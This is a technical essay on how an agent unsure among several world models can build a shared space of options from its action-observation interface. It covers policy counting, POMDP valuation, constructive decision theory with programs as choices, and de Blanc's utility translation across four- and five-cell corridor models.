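# Building a shared option space from an agent's common action-observation interface

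## Policies as options that every world model can assess

In decision theory, an agent chooses from a list of options. The list usually comes from a single description of the world, which specifies what the agent can act on, what actions are available, and what follows from them. Some agents take several world models seriously and have not settled on one. A world model is a hypothesis about which observations and outcomes follow from the agent's actions. Options drawn from one model are stated in that model's terms and may mean nothing in another.

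A shared option space is a list of options that the agent can evaluate in all of its candidate models. One proposal for building it starts from the agent's inputs and outputs rather than the models' vocabularies, because every model has to connect to those inputs and outputs, whatever else it contains.

### Options that do not carry over

An agent that has to cool a tank of gas might have both a classical model and a quantum model of the gas. In the classical model, the gas consists of small moving bodies, so "cool the gas by slowing its atoms" is a good option. In the quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. A model's *ontology* is the kinds of states and objects it uses to describe the world, and the quantum ontology may contain nothing that "atoms" refers to. If so, the agent cannot work out what the option would lead to in the quantum model, and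 it cannot compare the result with the classical one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives a similar example about an agent's goals.

An option described as "cool the gas" seems more likely to translate between world models than one described in terms of atoms, since most theories of gases include temperature. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) work out when such a translation is guaranteed. They imagine two modellers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observable quantities but explain them with different hidden variables. Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable Bob uses, only if hers meets two conditions. The observables must be independent of one another given its value, and each observable alone must be enough to determine it.

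The temperature of a gas in equilibrium passes the test because separate chunks of the gas have the same temperature, and their microscopic details are independent given that temperature. The bias of a die fails because a single roll does not reveal it. The test is this strict because Bob may use one of the observables as his hidden variable, and Alice must be able to recover her variable even from that.

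Translation is an unreliable basis for a list of options, even though it sometimes works and the theorem tolerates small errors in the conditions. Variables that meet both conditions do not always exist. The guarantee also requires Alice and Bob to assign the same probabilities to the observables in question, and an agent's candidate models may well differ on exactly the observations that bear on its choice. Even if both models contain temperature, "cool the gas" names a result, and the agent still has to output something to bring it about.

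### Interface, history and policy

The proposal therefore begins with what the agent can output. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an *interface* as a pair of finite sets, the actions and the observations, each with at least two members. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) also includes a fixed number of steps in the definition. Its example is a language model in conversation, where the actions are the messages the model can send and the observations are the messages the user can send.

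A *history* is the sequence of actions and observations so far. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability distribution over actions, to every history. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* has the name "agent function" for a mapping of this kind from what the agent has perceived to what it does, and separates it from the program that implements it. The mapping records behaviour only. If the agent is still thinking at some step, the entry for that step may be a null action. An *option*, from here on, is a whole policy. (Reinforcement learning uses the same word for a reusable sub-routine, which is something else.)

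An environment has the same form as a policy, with the roles of actions and observations exchanged. In the definitions of Abel and colleagues, an environment takes a history that ends in an action and returns a probability distribution over observations, so swapping the two sets turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. The two sides have only the symbols they exchange in common, which is enough for the proposal. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) points out that an agent can interact with any environment that has the same interface. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) adds that however complex the environment's inner workings are, the designer can still think of it as something that samples the next observation, given the history and the latest action. The same applies to a world model, so any policy can in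 principle run in any model with the right interface.

Single actions also belong to the interface, but the options should be whole policies because the value of an action depends on what the agent does later. If the agent evaluates "press the button" in two models and assumes a different continuation in each, it has evaluated two different courses of action. Fixed sequences of actions would solve this problem, but they would ignore everything the agent sees along the way.

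Using policies as options has drawbacks too. Someone who wants to choose "cool the gas" must instead choose a table of motor commands, which cools the gas in only some of the models. Abel and colleagues stress that agents running on computers have finite memory and must compress a growing history into a limited number of internal states. Over a long interaction, the list of policies will therefore include some that the agent could never carry out.

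### Counting the policies

Suppose the agent acts first and the interaction lasts n steps. A deterministic policy then needs one action for the start, one for each possible first observation, one for each possible pair of observations, and so on. Each of these slots can hold any action. Writing |A| for the number of actions and |O| for the number of observations, this gives

number of deterministic policies = |A|^(1 + |O| + |O|² + … + |O|ⁿ⁻¹).

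Aras, Dutech and Charpillet (2007), in *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps*, get the same number by drawing each policy as a tree with an action at every node and an observation on every branch. With two actions and two observations, a two-step tree has 3 nodes, which gives 2³ = 8 policies. A three-step tree has 7 nodes, which gives 128 policies. A ten-step tree has 1,023 nodes, which gives 2¹⁰²³ policies, a number with 308 digits.

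The formula counts one action choice for each sequence of observations, although a policy is defined over full histories, which also include actions. In the two-step case there are five such histories (the empty one and four action-observation pairs), which gives 2⁵ = 32 rules. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2011) explains why the smaller number suffices. An agent that follows a deterministic policy can infer its past actions from its observations. If its rule starts with a wait, whatever the rule prescribes after a press never applies. Rules that differ only in such unused prescriptions produce the same behaviour, and here four rules produce each behaviour.

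The shortcut fails for randomised policies, since an agent that tosses a coin at the first step may reach any of the five histories. There are also infinitely many randomised policies. Within a single model, though, the agent can ignore them without loss, because at least one of the best policies is deterministic, as Oliehoek and colleagues prove.

The number of policies also depends on whether the agent acts or observes first. Abel and colleagues have the agent act first and call this a matter of convenience, which is true for their theorems. In *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026), the agent observes first. A two-step policy then has 2 + 4 = 6 slots, so there are 64 policies instead of 8.

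A search can't go through 2¹⁰²³ policies one at a time, but it doesn't have to. Aras and colleagues represent each policy as a selection from the set of all possible sequences of actions and observations, which grows far more slowly than the number of policies. For ten steps with two actions and two observations, this set has 699,050 members. The list of policies is well defined, though searching it can still be hard.

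### The value of a policy in a model

World models are often *partially observable Markov decision processes*, or POMDPs. A POMDP has hidden states that change with the agent's actions, and the agent learns about them only through observations. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, writes several such models side by side. Model j has its own set of states, its own probabilities for how states change and what they show, and its own utility function Uʲ, which assigns a number to every sequence of states. (The raised j is a label and not a power.) Three ingredients carry no label: the actions, the observations and the number of steps. Models that match in these three are *compatible*, and a policy for one is then a policy for the other. The value of a policy π in model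 j is the expectation

Eʲ[Uʲ; π] = Σ Pʲ(s₁, …, sₙ; π) · Uʲ(s₁, …, sₙ),

where the sum runs over all sequences of model j's states. To get the probabilities, the agent starts with the model's probability for the first state and multiplies in three factors for each step i:

- Pʲ(oᵢ | sᵢ), the probability of the observation given the state;
- π(aᵢ | o₁ … oᵢ, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁), the probability of the action given the history;
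- Pʲ(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ), the probability of the next state.

It then adds up over the observations and actions. If the agent acts first, the first observation is simply empty.

Only the policy's factor lacks the label j. Everything about atoms or fields is in the other factors and in Uʲ, so the agent can use the same π in each model's sum, even though each sum runs over states that the other models don't include.

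The formula also requires a next-state probability for every action in every state. Oliehoek and colleagues explicitly make the corresponding assumption that the agent can select any action at any time. The formula requires complete probabilities for the observations as well. It does not put the resulting values on a common scale. U¹ and U² are functions on different sets of states, so even when two models share every option, a value of 5 in one has no settled meaning in the other.

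### The press-or-wait device

A small device illustrates these assumptions. The agent presses a button or waits, a sensor shows light or dark, and the agent then presses or waits again. A deterministic policy specifies the first action and a second action for each observation, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such policies.

In Model A, the device contains a battery that is full or low with equal probability. The figures that follow are invented. After a wait, the sensor shows light with probability 0.9 if the battery is full and 0.2 if it is low. A press at the second step then opens a valve if the battery is full, which is worth 10, and jams the valve if the battery is low, which is worth −10. Waiting twice changes nothing and is worth 0. The policy "wait, then press on light and wait on dark" opens the valve with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and jams it with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so its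 value is 4.5 − 1 = 3.5. The fixed sequence "wait, press" has value 5 − 5 = 0. The options are policies rather than action sequences because a policy can use the sensor reading to choose the next action, which here raises the value from 0 to 3.5. Model A also has figures for a press at the first step, so it assigns a value to all 8 policies.

Model B contains no battery. Its states are the positions of a latch, which locks the button whenever the sensor shows dark. The sensor may show dark after either first action, so any policy that calls for a press after dark may require an action that the agent cannot perform. Such a policy is *impossible* under Model B. Four policies never call for a press when the button is locked.

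Model C summarizes past runs of the device, all of which began with a wait. It gives complete predictions for what follows a wait at the first step and none for what follows a press. A policy is *undefined* in a model if the model's predictions for it are missing or incomplete. Four policies are undefined in Model C and four are defined.

| First step | After light | After dark | Model A | Model B | Model C |
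|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| press | press | press | has a value | impossible | undefined |
| press | press | wait | has a value | possible | undefined |
| press | wait | press | has a value | impossible | undefined |
| press | wait | wait | has a value | possible | undefined |
| wait | press | press | has a value | impossible | defined |
| wait | press | wait | has a value | possible | defined |
| wait | wait | press | has a value | impossible | defined |
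| wait | wait | wait | has a value | possible | defined |

Only 2 of the 8 policies pass both tests. In each, the agent waits first and waits again if it sees dark. The two policies differ only in what the agent does if it sees light.

All three models have the same two actions, two observations and two steps, so their interfaces match, but the agent can evaluate only 2 of the 8 policies in all three. It could treat those 2 as the shared option space, or it could keep all 8 and repair the gaps, for example by treating a press on a locked button as a wait or by assigning a stand-in value where Model C has none. A repair adds something the model did not contain, and the choice of repair can determine which policy ranks highest.

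Model A and Model B may predict different outcomes for "wait, then press on light and wait on dark", and a shared list of policies does not determine which outcome should count for more. Such disagreement is the mildest problem for the proposal, because every model still predicts an outcome for every policy under discussion.

Doubt about the interface is a more serious problem, because the argument for policies relied on all the models having the same outputs and inputs, and an agent can be unsure what those are. Suppose a fourth model allows the sensor a third reading, a flicker. A two-step policy then needs four entries instead of three, and there are 2⁴ = 16 such policies. None of the eight rows in the table is a complete policy for that model, because none has an entry for what to do after a flicker.

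## Constructive decision theory: programs as the objects of choice

Decision theory's standard definition of an option is weak because it depends on one particular description of the world, as "cool the gas by slowing its atoms" does. The definition comes from Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Gaifman and Liu, in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, list the four ingredients of his system: a set of possible states of the world, a set of consequences, a set of acts, and a preference relation over the acts.

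An *act* is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. In *Language-based Decisions*, Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021) compare an act to a long list with one entry for each way the world might be. Savage proved a *representation theorem* about preferences over acts. If a person's preferences satisfy his postulates, she chooses as if she assigned probabilities to states and utilities to outcomes, and preferred the act with the higher expected utility.

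### Why two people may have no acts in common

An act in Savage's sense is a function on a set of states, so two agents with different sets of states have no act in common. *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2009) gives the example of two investors who are interested in 100 shares of Google. One studies price/earnings ratios and the other studies astrological tables, and neither understands the other's terms. If each investor's states are built from his own terms, "buy 100 shares" is a different function for each of them, yet they can trade shares with each other.

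The same problem affects experiments. An experimenter who gives someone a word problem usually translates it into a choice among Savage's acts. If the answers violate the theory, the experimenter cannot tell whether the theory is wrong or the subject had different acts in mind.

Blume and colleagues therefore start from what a person can be observed to choose and construct the states and outcomes afterwards. Their 2021 version in the *Journal of Economic Theory* keeps this starting point.

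### Building the programs

The construction begins with two finite lists. *Primitive choices* are things a person can simply do, such as "buy 100 shares" or "press". *Primitive tests* are statements that may be true or false, such as "the sensor shows light". Words like "not" and "and" combine primitive tests into further tests. Every primitive choice is a program, and if a and b are programs and t is a test, then

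if t then a else b

is also a program. A richer version of the language adds programs that randomise, for example by doing a with probability 1/4 and b with probability 3/4.

These programs are pieces of text that mention no states or outcomes. A person gives them meaning through two interpretations. One assigns each test the set of states in which it is true, and the other assigns each primitive choice a function from states to outcomes. Together they turn every program into one of Savage's acts. Two people with different interpretations share the same programs but get different acts from them.

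An *atom* specifies whether each primitive test is true or false, so n primitive tests give 2ⁿ atoms. The atom determines the result of every test in a program, so a program without randomisation ends in one primitive choice for each atom and is equivalent to a table of those choices. With one test and two primitive choices, there are 2² = 4 such tables.

### The cancellation axiom

The main condition on preferences, cancellation, applies to any two sequences of programs, a₁, …, aₙ and b₁, …, bₙ, that prescribe the same primitive choices at every atom, counting repeats but ignoring order. It requires that if aᵢ is at least as good as bᵢ for every i from 1 to n − 1, then bₙ is at least as good as aₙ.

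Anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies this condition. The two sequences have the same total expected utility, so if each a except the last is at least as good as the corresponding b, the last b must be at least as good as the last a.

For example, suppose the agent with the press-or-wait device has already waited and is about to see the sensor. If it thinks "press on light, wait on dark" is at least as good as "always press", cancellation requires it to think "always wait" is at least as good as "wait on light, press on dark". Both comparisons are about whether to wait or press after dark, since the two programs in each pair give the same action after light.

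Cancellation is stronger than this case suggests. Blume and colleagues show that a ranking can be transitive and treat every such pair consistently, and still violate the axiom. Their counterexample has two states and three outcomes. In terms of programs, let x, y and z be three primitive choices, and suppose a person makes two comparisons:

- "x on light, y on dark" is at least as good as "y on light, x on dark";
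- "y on light, z on dark" is at least as good as "z on light, y on dark".

The first comparison implies that x's advantage over y is at least as large after light as after dark. The second implies the same about y's advantage over z. x's advantage over z is the sum of these two advantages, so it must also be at least as large after light as after dark. "x on light, z on dark" must therefore be at least as good as "z on light, x on dark". Cancellation requires this, but transitivity and consistency between pairs do not.

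Bjorndahl and Halpern use a version of the axiom in later work, but they concede in *Sequential Language-based Decisions* (2023) that it is "not particularly intuitive". They would like to break it into weaker conditions that are easier to judge.

### From a ranking to states and utilities

By the representation theorem, preferences over any chosen set of programs without randomisation have an expected-utility representation if and only if they satisfy a slightly extended form of cancellation. The representation consists of finite sets of states and outcomes, interpretations of the tests and primitive choices, and one or more pairs of a probability p and a utility function u. One program is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every pair. If the person can rank any two programs in the set, a single pair is enough and the atoms can serve as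 the states.

The device can illustrate the proof's two stages. Suppose an agent that has just waited ranks "press on light, wait on dark" first and "wait on light, press on dark" last, and is indifferent between the other two programs. The first stage treats light and dark as the states and assigns a number to each combination of state and choice, so that ordering the programs by their sums reproduces the agent's ranking. One solution gives 3.5 to a press after light, −3.5 to a press after dark, and 0 to any wait.

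| After light | After dark | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| press | wait | 3.5 + 0 = 3.5 |
| press | press | 3.5 − 3.5 = 0 |
| wait | wait | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| wait | press | 0 − 3.5 = −3.5 |

Model A assigns these values to the four policies that begin with a wait. The numbers 1 and −1 would give the same ranking.

The second stage splits each number into a probability and a utility. It redefines the outcomes as combinations such as "a press after light", assigns any positive probabilities to the states, and divides each number by the probability of its state. If light and dark each get probability 0.5, a press after light has utility 7 and a press after dark has utility −7. If light gets 0.2 and dark gets 0.8, the utilities are 17.5 and −4.375. The expected utilities of the four programs are the same in both cases. Model A's probability of light, 0.55, therefore can't be inferred from the ranking, and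 the battery no longer appears in the description.

The derived probability is therefore poor evidence of what the agent believes. Blume and colleagues accept that it makes sense to talk of beliefs and desires here only if something outside the theory justifies the choice of outcomes. The philosophers Meacham and Weisberg argue more broadly that representation theorems neither characterise a person's beliefs and utilities nor show that she ought to maximise expected utility. Their objection matters less for a shared list of options, because the list needs objects that people can rank without having the same states. The programs meet that need whether or not the derived probabilities describe anyone's beliefs.

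### One program and two decision makers

Blume and colleagues also consider cases where the outcomes are given in advance, such as sums of money, and count among the primitive choices. Fixing the outcomes makes it easier to see how two people can derive different states from the same program. Take

if light then press else wait

and suppose, with invented figures, that waiting pays $5 and that the only other possible payments are $10 and $0. Two people, Sam and Ruth, both consider a press after dark exactly as good as receiving $0. Sam considers a press after light exactly as good as receiving $10. Ruth ranks it strictly between $10 and $5.

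Two states, one with light and one with dark, are enough to represent Sam's preferences, but Ruth's need at least three. With only one light state, a press there would have to produce a single outcome, and no available payment lies strictly between $5 and $10. A press after light must therefore pay different amounts in different states, for example $10 in one and $0 in another, as in the table.

| Decision maker | State | What the program pays |
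|---|---|---|
| Sam | light | $10 |
| Sam | dark | $5 |
| Ruth | light, first kind | $10 |
| Ruth | light, second kind | $0 |
| Ruth | dark | $5 |

In constructive decision theory, the program is a single option that both people can rank without having to learn each other's states. Savage's framework would treat it as two functions, one on each person's set of states.

Ruth has no test that separates her two kinds of light. An observer might describe the first kind as "the battery is full" or as "the valve is clean", and her preferences would fit either description. Blume and colleagues make the same point with Google shares. One investor ranks the shares strictly between $50,000 and nothing but has no way to express "Google is a good investment". A second investor has that statement as a test. His preferences can have the same representation, but unlike the first investor, he can reason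 about the statement and discuss it with others.

### When equivalent programs look different

People often respond differently to two descriptions of the same thing, which psychologists call *framing*. In an experiment by McNeil and colleagues, some people's choices between surgery and radiation therapy depended on whether they received the data as survival rates or as death rates.

To handle such cases, Blume and colleagues give each decision maker a *theory*, a set of statements she takes to be true. The tests "90 of 100 patients survive surgery" and "10 of 100 patients die in surgery" produce four atoms. If the patient's theory includes the statement that the tests are equivalent, only two atoms are consistent with it. The programs "if 90 survive then surgery else radiation" and "if 10 die then surgery else radiation" then have the same table, so cancellation requires her to be indifferent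 between them.

If her theory lacks that statement, all four atoms remain. In two of them one test is true and the other false, so the two programs prescribe different treatments there. She can prefer one program to the other and still satisfy cancellation. She is maximising expected utility over states that include two impossible ones, even though she appears inconsistent from the outside.

Blume and colleagues suggest using the probability of the impossible states to measure the strength of the framing effect. This requires a probability determined by the person's preferences, which the theorem for programs without randomisation does not provide.

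Logical mistakes can be treated the same way. "Not ((not t₁ and not t₃) or (not t₂ and not t₃))" is equivalent to "(t₁ and t₂) or t₃", but few people would notice. Blume and colleagues allow for this by replacing atoms with arbitrary assignments of true and false to a finite list of tests, including compound ones, and the theorem still holds. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) describes another approach to framing, by Ahn and Ergin, in which a description is a way of dividing up a given set of states. That approach would bring back the original difficulty for people who have no states in common.

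### Policies as programs

After the device's first step, a policy is a program whose tests are raw observations and whose primitive choices are actions. The only theory required is that exactly one of the possible observations occurs. For example, the tests "light" and "dark" give four atoms, and the theory rules out two of them. Each program then reduces to a table with one action for each observation.

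The theory has to match the interface. If the sensor shows only light or dark, "if light then press else wait" and "if not dark then press else wait" are the same policy. If it can also flicker, they are different policies, because only the second presses after a flicker. Two models that allow different readings can therefore differ on whether two programs are equivalent.

The language also allows programs that are not policies, such as "if the battery is full then press else wait". A person could rank this program, but an agent with only a light sensor cannot carry out the test, and Model B contains no battery. Limiting the tests to observations excludes all such programs.

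A policy with several steps needs a way to put actions in sequence, which the original language lacks. Bjorndahl and Halpern add it in their 2023 paper, where "α; β" means "do α and then do β". The best of Model A's wait-first policies becomes

wait; if light then press else wait

and longer policies continue each branch with another action and another test. Every deterministic policy with finitely many steps can be written this way.

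Adding sequences changes what a state has to contain. In a one-step program, the atom that holds at the start determines the result of every test, but in the program above, the agent checks the sensor only after waiting, so the result depends on what the wait does. Bjorndahl and Halpern therefore use trees as states. The root of a tree records what is true at the start, and each later point records where each possible action would lead. For the device, a state has to specify what the sensor would show after a press and after a wait, even though the agent will do only one of them. With these larger states, they prove a representation theorem for programs of any finite length.

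Bjorndahl and Halpern's primitive actions have the form do(φ), which means "make φ true". One of their examples of φ is a minimum wage of $15. Many states may satisfy φ, so a *selection function* specifies which of them results from each starting state. In the 2021 paper, they point out that two people with the same probabilities and utilities could still rank actions differently because their selection functions differ. "Cool the gas" is an action of this form, and it is only as clear as φ is in each person's model.

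Motor commands avoid that difficulty if φ is a statement about the interface, such as "the last output was a press". All models with that interface can interpret φ, and the selection function then describes how the rest of the world responds to the press. With this choice of φ, the sequential theorem applies to policies.

### Gaps in one ranking and conflicts between two

The theorems represent one decision maker at a time. Suppose Sam and Ruth can also choose randomised programs, and both are indifferent between $5 and an even chance of $10 or $0. If $10 has utility 1 and $0 has utility 0, then $5 has utility 0.5 for each of them. Suppose both give light a probability of 0.5, which Ruth divides into 0.4 for her first kind of light and 0.1 for her second. The program "if light then press else wait" then has expected utility 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 for Sam and 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65 for Ruth.

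If offered a ticket that pays $10 with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing, Sam would keep the program and Ruth would take the ticket. The theory does not determine whose preference should prevail if they have to choose together. The two figures, like values from two different models, have no common scale, because multiplying all of Sam's utilities by 100 would represent his preferences equally well. Combining two parties' evaluations therefore requires something beyond their separate rankings.

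The framework allows gaps within a single ranking. Bjorndahl and Halpern assume that a person can compare any two programs, but Blume and colleagues think people may leave some comparisons unresolved because the options are obscure or the answer would take too long to work out. Representing a ranking with gaps may require several probabilities or several utility functions, and one program then counts as better than another only if it is better under all of them. It may also require additional states. For example, if someone cannot compare two primitive choices and has no tests, there is only one atom, but a representation with a single utility function needs at least two states.

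However, a missing comparison is different from a missing prediction. In every representation, each primitive choice is a function defined on all the states, so every program built from these choices has an outcome in every state. The person may be unable to say which of two programs she prefers, even though both are defined. The only direct way to fit Model C into the framework is to leave its four undefined policies out of the set. The framework also cannot represent a press that a locked button prevents.

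An agent with several candidate models also works in the opposite order from Blume and colleagues, who begin with a ranking of programs and derive states from it. The agent begins with several sets of states and needs a ranking. It could rank one policy at least as high as another only when that policy ranks at least as high under every model. For the four policies that begin with a wait, the ranking under each model satisfies the extended cancellation axiom, so the combined ranking does too, and the theorem applies to it.

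A ranking that requires all models to agree may cover very few pairs of policies. Suppose the agent considers Model A alongside a copy in which the sensor swaps light and dark. In Model A, "press on light, wait on dark" is worth 3.5 and "wait on light, press on dark" is worth −3.5. In the copy these values are reversed. "Always press" and "always wait" are worth 0 in both models, and they are the only two of the four policies that the agent can still compare. To choose between any other pair, it has to decide how much weight to give each model.

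## Two corridor models with the same motors and sensors

An agent does not have to weigh its models against each other if a single policy does best in all of them. To check for such a policy, it needs a goal that applies in every model, but designers usually state a goal in the terms of one. De Blanc uses the term *ontological crisis* for what happens when an agent adopts a new model and its utility function is not defined over that model's states. He proposes a way to translate the goal. In his test case, the interface stays fixed while the states behind it change, so the agent keeps the same options and only their values are in doubt.

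### The four-cell and five-cell corridors

De Blanc's models are POMDPs with finitely many hidden states and no utility function. The agent acts first, and each observation depends only on the state that follows the action. He calls the agent's outputs motor symbols and its inputs sensor symbols. He treats both alphabets as fixed properties of the agent's embodiment and considers only models that use them. He leaves the problem of replaced motors or sensors to others.

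A model with n states has an n × n matrix Tˣ for each action x. Column i of Tˣ lists the probabilities of the next state if the agent takes action x in state i. Column i of another matrix, A, lists the probabilities of the sensor symbols in state i.

In the test, the agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and a move against an end wall leaves it where it is. Its sensor shows only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which has utility 1. The other cells have utility 0. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc thinks the agent should still go to the right end, though he allows, "stretching plausibility a bit", that it might stand one cell short of it.

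### Choosing a translation

The translation is a map φ from the new model's states to the old one's. It may be uncertain, so it gives each new state a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state s is then an average of old utilities:

U₁(s) = Σ φ(r | s) · U₀(r),

where the sum runs over the old states r. Values in the two models now have a common scale, which a shared list of policies does not provide. De Blanc suggests that an agent could start out with a probability distribution over many models. Its programmers would write the utility function for one of them and translate it into all the others before turning the agent on.

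He wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are identical apart from those names, φ should match each state with its counterpart, and if they are nearly identical, φ should come close to doing so.

To measure closeness, he adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, which need not be a true inverse. Each model should be able to simulate the other through these maps. For example, to predict a move to the right in the five-cell corridor, the agent translates its cell with φ, applies the four-cell model's matrix for that move, and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. So φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ for every action x. A₀φ should also be close to A₁, so that the sensor predictions match. Both conditions have to hold in the other direction too.

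De Blanc measures the errors with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For two probability distributions p and q it is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(k) · ln [p(k) / q(k)],

which is 0 if they are equal and infinite if q rules out something that p allows. For matrices, he adds up the divergences of the columns. The best pair of maps minimises

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

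The two sensor terms follow de Blanc's verbal description. His printed formula instead has φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹, where the matrix dimensions do not match.

In an early online discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a reader objected that the paper never motivates this measure, which changes if p and q are swapped. The corridor supplies part of the motivation. Nothing in it is random, so each column adds −ln of the probability that the translation gives to the correct result, and an imperfect translation can still get a finite score. With p and q swapped, any probability on a wrong result would make the score infinite. No pair of maps could then get a finite score, because a move to the right can end in four different cells of the new corridor but only three of the old one, so no translation through the old model can reproduce the results exactly.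 Another commenter doubted the whole approach and thought it premature to look for specific algorithms while so many philosophical questions about ontologies remained open.

### The goal after translation

De Blanc searched for the maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making changes that improve the score. The search ended in several different local optima. The best of 10 runs gave this φ, with each row showing how one new cell translates:

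| New cell | Old cell 1 | Old cell 2 | Old cell 3 | Old cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The translated utility is 1 at the new right end and 0 everywhere else, so the goal carries over intact.

This goal is easy because the sensor detects it. If φ sent the new right end entirely to other old cells, A₀φ would give the reading "right end" a probability of 0 there, and the score would be infinite. This constraint does not apply to goals in the middle of the corridor. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four cells, the same φ would give utility 1 to new cell 4 and 0.496 to new cell 3, which may not be what its programmer intended.

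The simulation is also inaccurate in the middle of the corridor. Moving right from new cell 3 always leads to cell 4, but the detour through the old model gives cell 4 a probability of only 0.36 and the right end 0.50. Old cells translated into the new model and back return to themselves with probability 0.85 or more, while new cell 3, translated into the old model and back, does so with probability 0.276. De Blanc's observation that a state nearly returns to where it started is therefore fair for the old cells but not for new cell 3.

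The method also returns an answer even when no good one exists, because it has to translate every new state to something. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, discusses goals that lose their object altogether, such as the goal of finding one's sister when one has no sister. A φ for that case would still assign utilities. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it is not computationally tractable for large models.

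### Moving right three times, or until the end

The agent can list its policies without φ and needs φ only to evaluate them in the new model. Suppose it starts at the left end and has four steps, and both models include a third action, "wait", so that it can stop.

| Policy | Four cells | Five cells |
|---|---|---|
| Move right three times, then wait | reaches the right end | stops one cell short |
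| Move right until the sensor reports the right end, then wait | reaches the right end after three moves | reaches the right end after four moves |
| Move right four times | reaches the right end and pushes against the wall once | reaches the right end |

The first policy succeeds in one model and fails in the other, but it is the same option in both because it prescribes the same action after any given history. The second policy is also a single option, although the third sensor reading differs between the corridors and so its fourth action is a wait in one and a move in the other. With the translated goal, the agent can prefer the second policy to the first without deciding how likely each corridor is.

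A fixed sequence can do equally well in de Blanc's corridor, as the third policy shows, because the wall stops the agent where it needs to stop. But the agent needs the sensor if pushing against the right-hand wall does damage. A sequence that never pushes against that wall in the four-cell corridor takes the agent through the same cells in the five-cell one, so the agent never gets past cell 4. No fixed sequence can therefore reach the right end of both corridors safely, as the second policy does.

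Planning researchers call this kind of problem *generalized planning*, the search for one plan that solves a whole set of problems. *Generalized Planning With Procedural Domain Control Knowledge* (2019) takes its definition from Hu and De Giacomo, who require the problems to share their observations and actions but allow an action to have different results in different problems. Compatible models meet the same requirement. According to *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (2026), the solution to a single planning problem is usually a fixed sequence of actions, while the solution to a generalized one is a policy that chooses each action based on the current state and must reach the goal in every problem in the set.

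One of the test domains in *Scaling-up Generalized Planning as Heuristic Search with Landmarks* (2022) is a corridor, with the start and the goal at arbitrary cells. From 10 corridors of 5 to 14 cells, the planner found an 11-line program that moves the agent to the right end and, if the goal is not there, moves it left until it reaches the goal. The program also solved the validation problems, 50 corridors of 12 to 61 cells. Its generality leads to wasted movement, since in the worst case the agent takes twice as many steps as the corridor has cells.

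Policies of this kind can be very short. With three actions, three sensor readings and four steps, there are 3⁴⁰ (about 1.2 × 10¹⁹) deterministic policies, and writing one out in full takes 40 entries. But "move right until the sensor shows the right end, then wait" needs only three rules, one for each reading, if the agent treats its start as a left-end reading. This policy is a small *finite-state controller*, which chooses its action and next memory state from its current memory state and the latest observation. *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (2018) describes a controller with two memory states that a planner found for one arrangement of blocks. The same controller solves the problem for any number and arrangement of blocks.

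Generalized planners have an advantage over de Blanc's agent because each problem they receive comes with its own goal. His agent has a goal only for the old corridor and has to rely on φ for the new one.

### Models that no observation can separate

The agent can find out which corridor it is in by moving right three times and reading the sensor. Other pairs of models give the same probability to every sequence of observations, whatever the agent does. These models may differ only in what they call their states, but they can also differ in other ways. *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* (2026) starts from a model in which two hidden states produce observations with the same probabilities. It constructs a second model that matches the first on every sequence of actions and observations, although no renaming of states turns one into the other. In another example,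 *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (2026) alters one action so that the hidden state can jump between the two ends of a graph, and proves that even unlimited data from random exploration would not reveal the change.

Cells that look alike are not enough to cause this. The inner cells of de Blanc's corridors all give the same reading, but an agent that has just left the left end knows which cell it is in.

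The ambiguity becomes serious when the goal depends on the hidden difference. Suppose two models both have the four-cell corridor, and the robot's wheels also turn a valve behind the wall. No sensor detects the valve. In the first model, a command to move right leaves the valve open and a command to move left leaves it closed. In the second, the directions are reversed. The goal is to have the valve open at the end.

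Both models assign a value to every policy, so the shared option space is complete. "Move right three times" is worth 1 in the first model and 0 in the second. The agent cannot learn which value is correct, because both models assign the same probability to every observation. By Bayes' rule, the odds between the models therefore stay at their prior value however long the agent explores.

De Blanc's method does badly on this example. With the first model as the old one and the second as the new one, a φ that leaves the cells unchanged and swaps "open" with "closed" gets a perfect score of 0, because it makes every transition and sensor prediction match. The goal then becomes a closed valve in the second model, so the agent keeps moving right, which closes the valve if the second model is correct.

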